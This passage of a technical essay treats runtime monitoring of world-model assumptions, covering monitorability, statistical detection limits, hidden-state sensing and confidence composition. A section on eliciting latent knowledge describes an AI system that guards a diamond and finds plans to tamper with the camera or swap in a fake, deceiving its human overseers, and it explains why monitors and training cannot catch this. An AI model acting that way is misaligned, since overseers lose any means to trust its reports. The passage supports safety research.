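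Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use the same idea for *linear temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They tested 97 formulas from a collection of common specification patterns. Fischer (2025) reports in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* that for 43 of them, the monitor cannot reach a verdict on any run.

Suppose a robot's world model assumes that the friction under its wheels never falls below 0.3. If readings can be off by up to 0.05, a single reading below 0.25 refutes this assumption. No number of readings can confirm it, because friction could still fall below 0.3 later. The monitor may also detect a violation late, because the robot is already on the slippery patch when it takes the reading.

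By contrast, the assumption that a repair crew eventually comes can be confirmed by the crew's arrival but never refuted, because however long the wait, the crew may still come. Pnueli and Zaks would call this assumption monitorable, since a verdict remains possible at every moment until the crew arrives. But that doesn't help an engineer who wants an alarm when the assumption is false. From here on, an assumption is therefore called *monitorable* only in the narrower sense that finite observations can establish a violation.

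Suppose the model assumes that a crew eventually repairs *every* breakdown. The monitor can neither confirm nor refute this, because any record so far could be followed by a repair and no further breakdowns, which would make the assumption true, or by a breakdown that nobody ever repairs, which would make it false.

No finite sequence of moves can refute the assumption that the slip rate is 0.25. An infinite run would settle it, because the share of slips tends to the true rate with probability 1. A monitor sees only a finite part of the run, so it can reject the assumption only at a false-alarm level that someone has chosen.

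| Assumption | Can finite observations refute it? | Can they confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Friction never falls below 0.3 | yes, with one reading | no |
| A repair crew eventually comes | no | yes, when it arrives |
| After every breakdown, a crew eventually comes | no | no |
| The slip rate is 0.25 | only at a chosen error level | no |
| A repair crew comes within six hours | yes, after six hours | yes, when it arrives |

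The broader definition can also mislead when an assumption has several parts. Suppose the model assumes that friction never falls below 0.3 *and* that a crew eventually comes. A low friction reading would refute this at any time, so Pnueli and Zaks's definition counts it as monitorable. But if friction stays above 0.3 and the crew never comes, the assumption is false and the monitor never raises an alarm. The definition only requires that *some* continuation leads to a verdict, and the actual run may take a different one.

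### What prior knowledge adds

These results assume that any sequence of observations is possible, but an engineer usually knows that some sequences cannot happen. Henzinger and Saraç therefore define monitorability relative to an additional assumption, so the monitor only has to consider the continuations that this assumption allows.

Their first example concerns requests and acknowledgements, but it also applies to breakdowns and repairs. Suppose the engineer knows that if the robot breaks down a second time before anyone has repaired the first fault, no crew will ever come again. Observing two breakdowns without a repair in between then refutes the assumption that a crew comes after every breakdown. Without that knowledge, no observations could refute it. The monitor still can't detect every violation. If the robot breaks down once and no crew ever comes, the monitor never reaches a verdict,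 because a crew could still arrive later.

Henzinger and Saraç prove that for every property, some additional assumption makes all violations detectable. Their construction excludes exactly those violations that no finite record would reveal. For the assumption that a crew eventually comes, this leaves only the runs in which the crew comes, so the engineer would have to assume what she wanted to test. The additional assumption is always a *liveness* property, which means that every finite record has a continuation that satisfies it, so no observation can refute it.

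She may know something more useful, for example that a crew comes within six hours or not at all, because the dispatcher deletes old requests. If no crew has come after six hours, the monitor can then report that none will. The monitor can also check the six-hour limit, since a crew that arrives after seven hours refutes it.

Additional knowledge can also make a property unmonitorable in the sense of Pnueli and Zaks. One of Henzinger and Saraç's examples has the same structure as the assumption that friction never falls below 0.3 and that the wind eventually dies down for good. A friction reading below 0.3 can refute this assumption at any time. If the engineer already knows that friction never falls that low, only the wind assumption remains, and no finite series of readings can confirm or refute it because the wind can always change later. She loses no useful test, though, because no monitor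 could have detected a violation of the wind assumption anyway.

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) builds monitors from a requirement and a full or partial model of the system. The monitor tracks all the states the system could be in, given the model and the observations so far. If every continuation from those states violates the requirement, the monitor reports a violation, possibly well before it happens. On a bottling line, for example, a bottle that leaves the first station without its ingredient will still lack it at the end of the line, so the monitor can report the violation at the first station. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends the approach to requirements with time limits and to observations whose timing is uncertain. Its experiments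 illustrate that a model can allow earlier verdicts, as well as verdicts about events that nobody can observe directly.

Observations that fit no state of the model refute it, and the monitor can report this separately. However, the observations may also fit a wrong model. The monitor then produces false conclusions about hidden states and future events without any sign of error. If an engineer has proved safety against the same model, the proof and the monitor would then fail together. She can safely use only knowledge she would trust even if the part of the model under test were false.

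### When the error can go to zero

When chance plays a role and the monitor can't observe the state, certainty is usually out of reach, but the monitor may still be able to make its errors as rare as anyone likes. Sistla, Zefran and Feng (2011), in *Monitorability of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, introduced a definition for this case, which Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, restate for *hidden Markov chains*. Such a chain moves at random between finitely many states, and the monitor sees only an output that several states may share. With probability 1, every run ends up in a group of states that it never leaves, and the designer labels each such group good or bad. The system is monitorable in this sense if for every ε > 0 there is a monitor with

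P(alarm | bad run) ≥ 1 − ε and P(alarm | good run) ≤ ε.

Here ε is a tolerance for the monitor's errors, unrelated to the bound from the safety proof. A system qualifies only if false alarms and missed detections can both become arbitrarily rare.

Kiefer and Sistla prove that this is possible exactly when the *total variation distance* between the good and the bad runs is 1. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of infinite observation sequences, between a set's probability in a good run and its probability in a bad run. At distance 1, some set contains practically all bad runs and practically no good ones. A permanent wind satisfies this condition, because the share of slips tends to 0.45 in the wind and to 0.25 without it.

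If a gust lasts only for the first ten moves, the distance is about 0.51, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any monitor add up to at least 0.49. With α at 5%, every monitor misses at least 61% of such gusts. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the moves after the tenth look the same whether or not there was a gust.

When the distance is 1, Kiefer and Sistla construct a monitor that raises an alarm on every bad run with probability 1 and on a good run with probability at most ε. On bad runs, the expected number of observations before the alarm grows in proportion to log(1/ε), as it does for the betting monitors. They also show that an algorithm can check whether the distance is 1 in time polynomial in the number of states. Sistla and colleagues had mistakenly claimed that no algorithm could decide monitorability for finite systems.

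Counting how often each output occurs is sometimes not enough because, as Kiefer and Sistla point out, the order may matter. For example, a robot can have a long-run slip rate of exactly 25% but be more likely to reach the drop because its slips come in clusters.

These monitors need exact models of both good and bad behavior. They can supply the missed-detection term m(d) for a failure someone has described, but they don't help with ρ, the probability of a failure nobody has analysed. If the true slip rate could be anything other than 0.25, no fixed number of observations would be enough to tell the difference, because the rate could be arbitrarily close to 0.25.

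*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) checks whether a given monitor makes any errors within a fixed number of steps. An error is either a missed alarm, where an observation sequence implies a high risk under the hidden Markov model but does not trigger the monitor, or a false alarm, where a sequence triggers the monitor although the risk is low. Verification can show that a monitor makes neither error, but it relies on the hidden Markov model to determine which sequences count as risky. If that model is wrong, a monitor that passes the check can still miss real danger.

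### Predicting what happens eventually

Fischer looks for useful verdicts on properties that ordinary monitors never decide, such as the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer. He assumes that a fixed Markov chain with finitely many states generates the run and that the monitor can observe every state. The monitor doesn't need the chain or its size as input, but it does need a lower bound p_min > 0 on the probability of every possible transition.

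The monitor works in three steps:

1. It records every state and transition so far and treats them as if they were the whole chain. Of all possible chains, this one, with the observed frequencies as probabilities, makes the record most likely.
2. It finds the set B of states among which the run is currently circulating. If the recorded chain is the whole chain, the run stays in B forever and visits all of it again and again. The property then holds with probability 0 or 1, and the monitor gives the verdict "false" or "true" accordingly.
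3. It calculates a confidence score. The verdict can be wrong only if there is an undiscovered way out of B. Such an exit would have probability at least p_min, so the run would miss it on m occasions with probability at most (1 − p_min)ᵐ. The score is the inverse, (1/(1 − p_min))ᵐ, where m is the number of times the run has left the least visited state in B.

Suppose the robot has broken down for the first time and records its state once an hour while it waits. If p_min is 5%, the score for the verdict that no crew will ever come reaches 100 after about 90 hours. With a p_min of 0.1%, this takes about 4,600 hours. Fischer shows that without a lower bound on the probabilities, the score would always be 1, because the exit could be arbitrarily unlikely.

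So p_min lets a monitor collect evidence against "eventually", but the engineer has to justify the number. If a transition's probability is positive but below p_min, the record gives no sign of this until the transition has happened at least once. The score is a likelihood ratio, not the probability that the verdict is right. Fischer deliberately avoids such a probability because it would require treating the system as a random draw from a known population.

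Because the method predicts how a fixed chain will behave in the long run, it also cannot detect that the system has changed. Once the crew has come and the robot has later broken down again, the recorded loop includes a repair, and the verdict changes to "true". If the repair company then goes bankrupt, the verdict will stay "true" even if the robot waits for years.

Fischer proves that with probability 1 the verdict eventually becomes correct and the score grows without limit. The time this takes depends on the size of B, since the score counts visits to B's least visited state. In simulations, he used the monitor to estimate how often runs of a chain satisfy a property. Stopping each run at a score of 100 worked better than giving all runs the same length when the loops were small, but became less efficient when they were large.

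### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

The engineer can avoid the problem by proving safety under a stronger assumption that is monitorable. She can assume that a crew comes within D hours, rather than eventually. The monitor raises the alarm after D hours without a crew, so it detects every violation on time. She may need the deadline for the proof anyway, for instance to show that the robot's battery lasts until the crew arrives.

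The deadline can cause false alarms, because a crew may come after it even though the original assumption is true. To calculate how often this happens, she needs a probability distribution for the waiting time. Suppose the average wait is two hours and the probability of waiting longer than t hours is e^(−t/2). A deadline of six hours then gives a false alarm in 5% of breakdowns. To keep the probability of *any* false alarm in 100 breakdowns below 5%, she allows 0.05% for each breakdown, which requires a deadline of about 15 hours.

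This result depends heavily on how common very long waits are. If the probability of waiting longer than t hours is 1/(1 + t/2)² instead, the average wait is still two hours, but the 15-hour deadline now gives about a 74% probability of at least one false alarm in 100 breakdowns. Lowering that probability to 5% would take a deadline of about 87 hours. So the stronger assumption is monitorable, but its false-alarm level depends on an assumption about waiting times. As with the slip rate, she can reject that assumption only at a chosen error level.

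The same approach is harder to apply to the slip rate. The engineer might assume that no block of 100 moves contains more than 40 slips. If the slip rate is 0.25, each block has about a 0.03% chance of violating this assumption, so the chance of a false alarm over 10,000 moves is about 3%. In the wind, about 82% of blocks violate it. This makes it quite a good test for wind, but it is too weak to replace the old assumption in the proof, because it allows ten slips in a row, which would carry the robot over the drop.

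She could instead assume that the robot never gets three cells to the right of its starting point. This rules out the accident without any assumption about probabilities. The monitor for this assumption is the one that tracks the certificate's value and raises the alarm on cell 3, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%.

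## Wrong models that predict the observations correctly

The monitor that raises its alarm on cell 3 works only if it can observe which cell the robot is on. A world model can be wrong about the danger and still predict every observation correctly. No choice of features would let a monitor detect such an error, although better features could reveal errors that cancelled in a summary score.

### The most any monitor can detect

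Let P be the probability distribution that the world model assigns to the observations up to some time, and let Q be their distribution in the true environment. As before, the total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Whether the monitor has raised an alarm depends only on the observations, so an alarm is one of the events A. Its probability is at most α if the model is right. Therefore

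Q(alarm) ≤ P(alarm) + TV(P, Q) ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

For a robust model, this holds for every admissible P, so the P nearest to Q sets the limit. The limit can be loose. For the ten-move gust at α = 5%, it is 56%, but no monitor reaches 40%.

Suppose the true environment and the model's environment run side by side and produce identical observations until harm occurs in the true one. Any alarm before the harm also occurs in the model's environment, where the probability of an alarm is at most α. So the monitor fails to detect the model's error before any harm with probability at least 1 − α. If the true probability of harm is H, the probability of harm without a prior alarm is at least H − α.

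This limits how often a monitor raises alarms, but not which runs it raises them in. If H is smaller than α, a monitor could in principle raise its alarms in exactly the runs that lead to harm. The monitor that tracks the certificate's value does something similar when it can observe the robot approaching the drop.

Wan and colleagues prove a related limit for gates that approve or reject actions. If an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, three quantities must sum to at least 1: the probability that the gate rejects the action in the first state, the probability that it approves something unsafe in the second, and the total variation distance between the observations in the two states. If the observations have the same distribution in both states, that distance is 0, so a gate that approves something unsafe in the second state at most 5% of the time must reject the safe action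 in the first at least 95% of the time.

A small distance is less of a problem if the same error keeps producing evidence. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) covers independent observations that all follow one fixed distribution. Its theorem implies that a valid test can be certain to detect a given wrong model eventually if, for some n, some event about n observations is more probable in reality than under every distribution the model admits. If no such event exists, the probability of an alarm never exceeds α, because otherwise "an alarm within n observations" would be such an event for some n. Eventual detection may still come too late to prevent harm.

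### A dangerous quantity that no sensor measures

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. A safety filter, trained inside a learned world model, had to take over and lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. The wax's temperature is hard to judge from ordinary colour images. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with colour images alone, but lifted it every time when an infrared camera was added.

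A classifier using the colour images correctly judged whether the wax was too hot in 87% of cases. That figure is misleading because the wax was safe most of the time. With safe and unsafe cases weighted equally, its accuracy falls to 63%, and guessing would achieve 50%. Kim and colleagues estimate that the colour images remove only about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80% for infrared images.

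The missing temperature reading does not explain all the failures. Another filter also received only colour images, but its world model had been trained to predict infrared images. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it tended to do so too early and at widely varying temperatures.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses *state aliasing* to mean that a model's internal state does not distinguish situations that differ in reality. The model may discard an important feature or handle the history badly, which a better model can correct. The observations may also be insufficient, which only new observations can correct. The survey reports that state aliasing affects predictions and behavior in test environments. For a related problem, outdated information in a model's memory, it found no measured link to harm in deployed systems.

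*Non-linear estimation is easy* (2007) explains the general result in control theory that no monitor can distinguish a fault from normal operation unless the fault affects the measured output. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) examines when an unmeasured quantity must stay at zero, or return to it, while the output is zero.

### Sensors that report what the model expects

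*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If our robot checked for wind with such a gauge, the readings would match its model in any weather. The robot's slips would still reveal the wind if something measured its position. But if the position sensor also failed, and its software filled in the missing readings by simulating the world model, the monitor would be comparing the model with itself. With α = 5%, it would then raise an alarm in at most 5% of runs. In the usual wind, the robot on the endless line reaches the drop in 13.4% of runs, so at least 8.4% of runs would end there without an alarm.

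*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses a case in which the system's own planning causes this. An AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system searches for actions whose forecast footage people would judge to be good. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good.

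In this example, the predictor can forecast the camera footage perfectly, so a monitor that compares forecasts with footage detects no error, even after a theft. The error is in inferring that the diamond is there because the camera shows it. A gauge jams by accident, but the search selects plans for footage that people approve of, so it may find plans that deceive them. Even if such errors are rare in ordinary operation, that is no reason to expect them to be rare under a powerful search.

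If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage from a camera that a thief has tampered with, its internal calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information *latent knowledge*. They consider training an additional component, the *reporter*, to extract it and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit these answers equally well:

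- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal calculations into an honest answer.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

Their answers differ only when the footage would deceive a person. The training data contain no such cases, so training, like the monitor, cannot distinguish the two possibilities from the available observations.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not show that dishonest systems are likely, and it does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal calculations.

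### Errors in places the system has not been

A monitor tests the model only where the system goes, but a proof may rely on the model being right in every state and for every action. Suppose the model omits a hole 40 cells to the left of the robot's starting point. The robot drifts left by half a cell per move on average, so it reaches the hole after about 80 moves, and every prediction is correct until then. Harm is practically certain, and with α = 5%, about 95% of runs or more end in the hole without a prior alarm. The monitor that tracks the certificate's value does not help either, because the certificate falls with distance from the drop and is close to zero at the hole.

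The same problem arises with actions the system did not take. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, point out that operating data record outcomes only for the actions a system took. Their main example is a car turning left across oncoming traffic. Other drivers respond differently depending on whether the car waits, creeps forward or accelerates, so data from times when it waited do not show how they would respond if it accelerated.

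Kurečka and colleagues define an environment as consistent with a model if the model is right after every history that can occur. Under this definition, a robot that never locks its wheels could have no working brakes and still count as consistent with a model in which the brakes work, so an alarm about the brakes would be a false alarm. This matters for the error sum because a fallback such as locking the wheels is often the action the system has used least. The absence of an alarm in normal operation is then no evidence that β, the bound on harm after the fallback takes over, is correct.

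### Harm without warning

Suppose the model puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion per step, while the true probability is one in a hundred thousand. Apart from the catastrophe, nothing observable ever happens. A bettor who knows the true probability uses the ratio of true to modelled probability as her payoff:

- A quiet step multiplies her wealth by (1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 0.99999.
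- A catastrophe multiplies it by 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁹ = 10,000.

Her wealth falls slowly until the first catastrophe, which comes after 100,000 steps on average. By that time she has about 37% of her starting capital. The catastrophe raises this to about 3,700 times her starting capital, far above the threshold of 20, so the alarm goes off only when the harm occurs. In about 0.2% of runs, the catastrophe comes after more than about 620,000 steps, which is too late for it to trigger the alarm.

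No other monitor does better, because the observations before the catastrophe are the same in both environments, so the probability of an earlier alarm is at most α. Under the model, the probability of a catastrophe over 100,000 steps is 0.01%, but the true probability is 63%. With α = 5%, at least 58% of runs end in a catastrophe without a prior alarm.

The usual formula for the average delay, log(1/α) divided by the divergence between the true and modelled distributions, is misleading here. It assumes that evidence accumulates in small amounts, but all of the evidence against this model arrives with the catastrophe. With a divergence of about 0.000082 per step, the formula gives a delay of about 36,500 steps, which would put the alarm well before the average catastrophe.

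Quiet steps even count as evidence for the wrong model. After 100,000 of them, the record is 2.7 times as likely under that model as under the truth. An engineer would need about 300,000 quiet steps to show at the 5% level that the rate is below one in 100,000, and about three billion to show that it is below one in a billion.

Our robot in the wind is in a better position because it can reach the drop only if it slips ten more times than it moves successfully, and each slip adds evidence against the model.

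An engineer can sometimes get such warnings by observing the events that lead up to the catastrophe. For example, suppose the catastrophe happens only when two independent safeguards fail in the same step. In the model, each safeguard fails with probability about one in 32,000, but the true probability is one in 316. The catastrophe rates are the same as before, but now one of the safeguards fails alone about once in 158 steps, and each such failure multiplies the bettor's wealth by about 100. The alarm usually comes within a few hundred steps, and in more than 99% of runs it precedes the catastrophe. This relies on the safeguards failing independently. If a single cause disables both at once, there may be no earlier failures to observe.

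Kim and colleagues tested a similar difference between recognising harm and predicting it. Their robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A classifier recognised a spill from camera images with 99% accuracy once it had happened. But the camera-based world model had put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once in 50 trials.

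Learning from past accidents is difficult when there are so few. Ma and colleagues cite research on the "curse of rarity" in autonomous driving, which means that safety-critical events make up a rapidly shrinking share of the data as situations become more complex. They add that calibrating a model's probabilities better cannot recover a hazard the model does not represent.

### Extra sensors and deliberate tests

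Adding a sensor can increase but never reduce the total variation distance between the predicted and the actual observations. The infrared camera and the touch sensor show how much this can help. But the engineer has to know what to measure, and the new sensor can also fail.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they are not satisfied with relying on them because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that deceive them all. They also think it is dangerous to depend on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI system that is supposed to guard it.

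Another remedy is to take actions that provide new information. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) distinguishes passive fault diagnosis, which uses measurements from routine operation, from active diagnosis, which adds a test signal. Engineers can look for the smallest signal that makes a fault detectable. For example, occasionally commanding a heating valve to close can reveal that it no longer closes completely. Ma and colleagues suggest that a car with a blocked view could creep forward to see more before it turns.

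Such tests interrupt the system's work and can be dangerous themselves. The engineer may also need many of them. To show with 95% confidence that locked wheels fail at most once in a thousand uses, the engineer needs about 3,000 successful tests in a row. The tests have to include the conditions in which the robot will need the brakes, such as strong wind.

Wan and colleagues prove that no test can distinguish two states that produce the same observations under every possible action. If the observations differ slightly, repeating tests helps only gradually. For a linear sensor with normally distributed noise, they show that after T tests the total variation distance between the two states' observation distributions is at most √T/2 times the largest shift any test can produce, measured in standard deviations of the noise. To detect an error with probability 95% at α = 5%, a monitor needs a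 distance of at least 0.90. If the best test shifts the reading by 1% of the standard deviation, this takes at least 32,400 tests.

### Cautious bounds and requirements on readings

When an engineer cannot measure a quantity, she can assume the worst value she considers possible. Suppose the wax starts at 60 °C and she assumes that the hotplate heats it by at most 2 °C per second. The robot then has to lift the pan within six seconds to keep the wax below 72 °C. If the plate heats it by only 0.5 °C per second, the wax reaches 63 °C and the work takes longer than necessary. If a defective plate heats it by 3 °C per second, the wax reaches 78 °C, and without a thermometer nothing reveals that the assumed limit was wrong. Like any widening of the model, the bound lets the proof cover more cases, but the proof still depends on an assumption that the monitor cannot test.

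Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe without resolving ambiguity in the observations. The designer can prove beforehand that the dangerous state is unreachable, the system can restrict itself to actions that are safe in every state it cannot rule out, or the fallback can take over. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) makes the monitor itself cautious by requiring its risk estimates to be at least as conservative as those of an ideal monitor, but acknowledges that even the ideal monitor can misjudge the risk.

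The rice experiment shows what caution costs. Kim and colleagues allowed the robot to pour only if the predicted probability of a spill was below a threshold. They used 50 recorded spills to set it, so that the robot would wrongly allow about 12% of spills, provided that new trials resembled the recorded ones. The threshold was 2% with the camera alone and 24% with camera and touch sensor. These are the results of 50 trials for each combination:

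| Sensors | Full bottle: robot pours and spills | Empty bottle: robot refuses to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

The camera-only robot's two error rates add up to 96%. According to the theorem of Wan and colleagues, they would have to add up to at least 100% if full and empty bottles looked identical. The touch sensor left the spill rate unchanged but let the robot do much more of its work.

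Finally, the engineer can state the safety requirement in terms of observable quantities. When the system's state is only partly visible, the model of Kurečka and colleagues predicts the observations instead of the state, and their monitor tests these predictions. A requirement such as "the thermometer never shows more than 72 °C" also concerns only observations, so the monitor can detect every violation. But a jammed thermometer could satisfy this requirement while the wax burns, and a camera that a thief has tampered with could satisfy "the camera shows a diamond". The guarantee then covers only the readings, and someone still has to justify assuming that safe readings mean a safe system.

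## Joined guarantees that have been worked out

The error sum depends on p, the probability that the world model fails, and m(d), the probability that the monitor misses the failure. The value of p for the robot was invented. Engineers in robotics, satellite navigation and nuclear safety have looked for values they could justify, to combine a safety argument and a monitor into a single number.

### Confidence in a proof's assumptions

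In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) studied vehicles controlled by neural networks. Their verifier can prove that a vehicle stays safe, but only for certain starting states, equations of motion and sensor errors. They write these assumptions as a logical formula, such as "A₁ and A₂". The formula is *sufficient* if the verifier has proved safety for every case in which the formula is true.

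Each assumption has its own monitor, which uses the observations to compute a *confidence*, an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds. The simplest rule for "A₁ and A₂" is to multiply the two confidences, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The product serves as an estimate of the probability that the vehicle will be safe, which a betting monitor does not provide.

A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, the assumption holds in 72% of the cases where it outputs a confidence of 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues measure miscalibration in two ways. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the confidence and the true frequency. The *conservative calibration error* is the largest amount by which the confidence exceeds the true frequency at any output, so it counts only overconfidence.

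The proof makes it possible to carry a limit on overconfidence over from the assumptions to safety itself. Let A be a sufficient formula, S the event that the vehicle is safe and M the combined confidence. Then

P(S | M = x) = P(A | M = x) · 1 + P(not A | M = x) · P(S | not A, M = x) ≥ P(A | M = x).

The factor 1 comes from the verifier's proof that the vehicle is certainly safe if A holds. The second part of the sum can't be negative, so if the confidence x exceeds the probability of the assumptions by at most e, it also exceeds the probability of safety by at most e (Theorem 7). A vehicle that violates its assumptions may still be safe by luck, but that only makes the true probability of safety higher than the stated one.

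Theorem 6 bounds the expected calibration error for safety by e₁ + e₂ + e₃. This error also counts underconfidence, so runs that are safe despite violating the assumptions matter. The term e₁ is an upper bound on the probability that a real run is safe but the model cannot produce it, e₂ is an upper bound on the probability that a run of the model is safe but violates the assumptions, and e₃ is the combined monitor's calibration error for the assumptions.

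But the verifier proves safety for the model, so the factor 1 is justified only if A includes the statement that the real vehicle behaves like one of the verified models. One of the monitors therefore has to estimate the probability that the world model is right. The theorems take the quality of that estimate as given.

### When multiplying is justified

The product requires two independence conditions. A₁ and A₂ must be independent of each other given the combined confidence. Each assumption must also be independent of the combined confidence given its own monitor's output, which means that the other monitor provides no further information about that assumption.

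Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating the assumptions as independent is a conservative simplification unless the violations share a cause. That exception applies to redundant parts, where the formula is "A₁ or A₂". If each of two sensors works with probability 0.9, independence gives a probability of 0.99 that at least one works, but the true probability is 0.9 if the same cause always disables both. For "A₁ and A₂", a shared cause makes the independence estimate too cautious. Independence gives 0.81, but the true probability is 0.9 if both assumptions always fail together. The estimate is too optimistic if the assumptions tend to fail on different occasions, though only slightly in this example, where the true probability is at least 0.8.

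The second condition looks more doubtful. In both case studies, the first monitor estimates the vehicle's state using the equations of motion, and the second monitor tests whether those equations are right. If the second monitor reports a mismatch, there is less reason to trust the first monitor's output.

Even with both conditions, the proved limit on overconfidence is loose. If the product of the two monitors' confidences is 0.5, each confidence must be at least 0.5. The proof uses nothing else about them, so it guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.25. The theorem therefore does not rule out the product overstating this probability by 0.25, even if both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

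### A car on a hill and a vehicle under water

The first case study is the mountain car, whose engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it must gather speed on the opposite slope. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. A₁ holds if the starting position and sensor errors are among those for which the proof succeeded, and A₂ holds if the car moves as the model predicts on the gentler of two possible hills. Ruchkin and colleagues simulated 2,002 runs.

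In the second study, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. A detailed simulator replaced the real world and produced 194 runs. In a third of them, a fin could get stuck, which violates A₂.

Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated the monitors on a random half of the data and tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. These are the average errors in predicting safety:

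| Monitor | Car: expected error | Car: largest overconfidence | Vehicle: expected error | Vehicle: largest overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Second alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product, calibrated for caution | 0.223 | 0.176 | 0.310 | −0.080 |

The product is clearly better than either monitor alone for the car. For the underwater vehicle, it outperforms the first monitor by 0.004, but results varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between random splits, so the study does not show that multiplying helped there.

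The results agree with the theorems. For every combination rule in the study, the overconfidence about safety was no larger than the overconfidence about the assumptions. When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe in 18% of cases and the vehicle in 6%. With these shares in place of e₁ + e₂, Theorem 6 limits the product's expected error to about 0.27 for the car and 0.17 for the vehicle, and the measured errors are well below these limits.

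The monitor of the world model was the weaker one in both studies. Its expected error in judging its own assumption was 0.157 for the car, compared with 0.021 for the other monitor, and 0.197 for the vehicle, compared with 0.100.

The last row of the table shows the results of penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration to try to remove it. This worked for the underwater vehicle but nearly tripled the expected error. It hardly changed the car's overconfidence, because the second monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for final decisions about safety.

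An overconfidence of 0.18 means a stated confidence of 0.95 may correspond to a true probability of only 0.77. Better monitors would reduce this error, but the amount of data also limits how strong the guarantee can be. Even if all 194 underwater runs had been safe, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of runs end in harm.

The calibration also depends on how common faults were in the data. Suppose a fault is present in one third of the validation runs, and the monitor's output of 0.9 for "no fault" is correctly calibrated on those runs. The odds of no fault are then 2:1 before the observation and 9:1 after it, so the observation multiplies the odds by 4.5. In waters where 80% of runs have the fault, the same observation raises the odds from 1:4 to only 4.5:4, a probability of 53%, but the monitor still outputs 0.9. In the error sum, p is a separate term that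 can be questioned directly, but here it is implicit in the choice of validation runs.

### Dividing a risk of one in ten million

Satellite navigation uses an explicit prior probability for each fault. An aircraft calculates its position from its measured distances to satellites, and a satellite with a faulty clock can make that position wrong. In *advanced receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (ARAIM), the onboard receiver checks for such faults by comparing the measurements with each other.

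The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a European and American expert group, describes a reference algorithm for runway approaches with vertical guidance. In an LPV-200 approach, the position error must not exceed 35 metres vertically or 40 metres horizontally. The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds either limit and the pilots get no alert within the permitted time. This risk must not exceed 10⁻⁷ per approach.

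The algorithm divides this risk among hypotheses about which satellites are faulty. If pₖ is the prior probability of hypothesis k, then

integrity risk ≤ P(hazardous error with no fault) + Σ pₖ · P(hazardous error and no alert | fault k) + P(unmonitored fault).

In September 2026, workshop slides from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, still presented the integrity risk as a sum over faults of this kind.

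The second factor of each product is a missed-detection probability, and the receiver can limit it without knowing how large the fault is:

1. For each monitored hypothesis, it calculates a second position that leaves out the suspected satellites.
2. It raises an alert if this position differs from the full one by more than a threshold T.
3. If there is no alert, the full position is within T of the second one. The full position can then be wrong by more than a distance L only if the second position is wrong by more than L − T in the same direction.
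4. If the hypothesis is true, the second position uses only healthy satellites. Its error has a known standard deviation σ, so the probability of such an error is at most Q((L − T)/σ), where Q is the upper tail of the normal distribution.

(The full formula also allows for small constant errors in healthy satellites.)

A fault that moves the position by less than T may go unnoticed, but it does little damage, unlike a light wind in the robot's case.

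### One approach worked through

Suppose the receiver sees 16 satellites from two constellations, such as GPS and Galileo. For illustration, assume each satellite is faulty with probability 10⁻⁵ per approach and each constellation has a common fault with probability 10⁻⁸.

The two constellations and 16 satellites allow 2¹⁸ combinations, or about 262,000. The receiver does not monitor them all. It adds hypotheses to its list, beginning with single faults and taking the most probable first, until the total probability of the rest is below a cap, which the subgroup sets at 8 · 10⁻⁸. After the 16 single-satellite faults, what remains is:

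- two or more faulty satellites, with 120 possible pairs and a total probability of about 1.2 · 10⁻⁸;
- a common fault in either constellation, with a total probability of 2 · 10⁻⁸.

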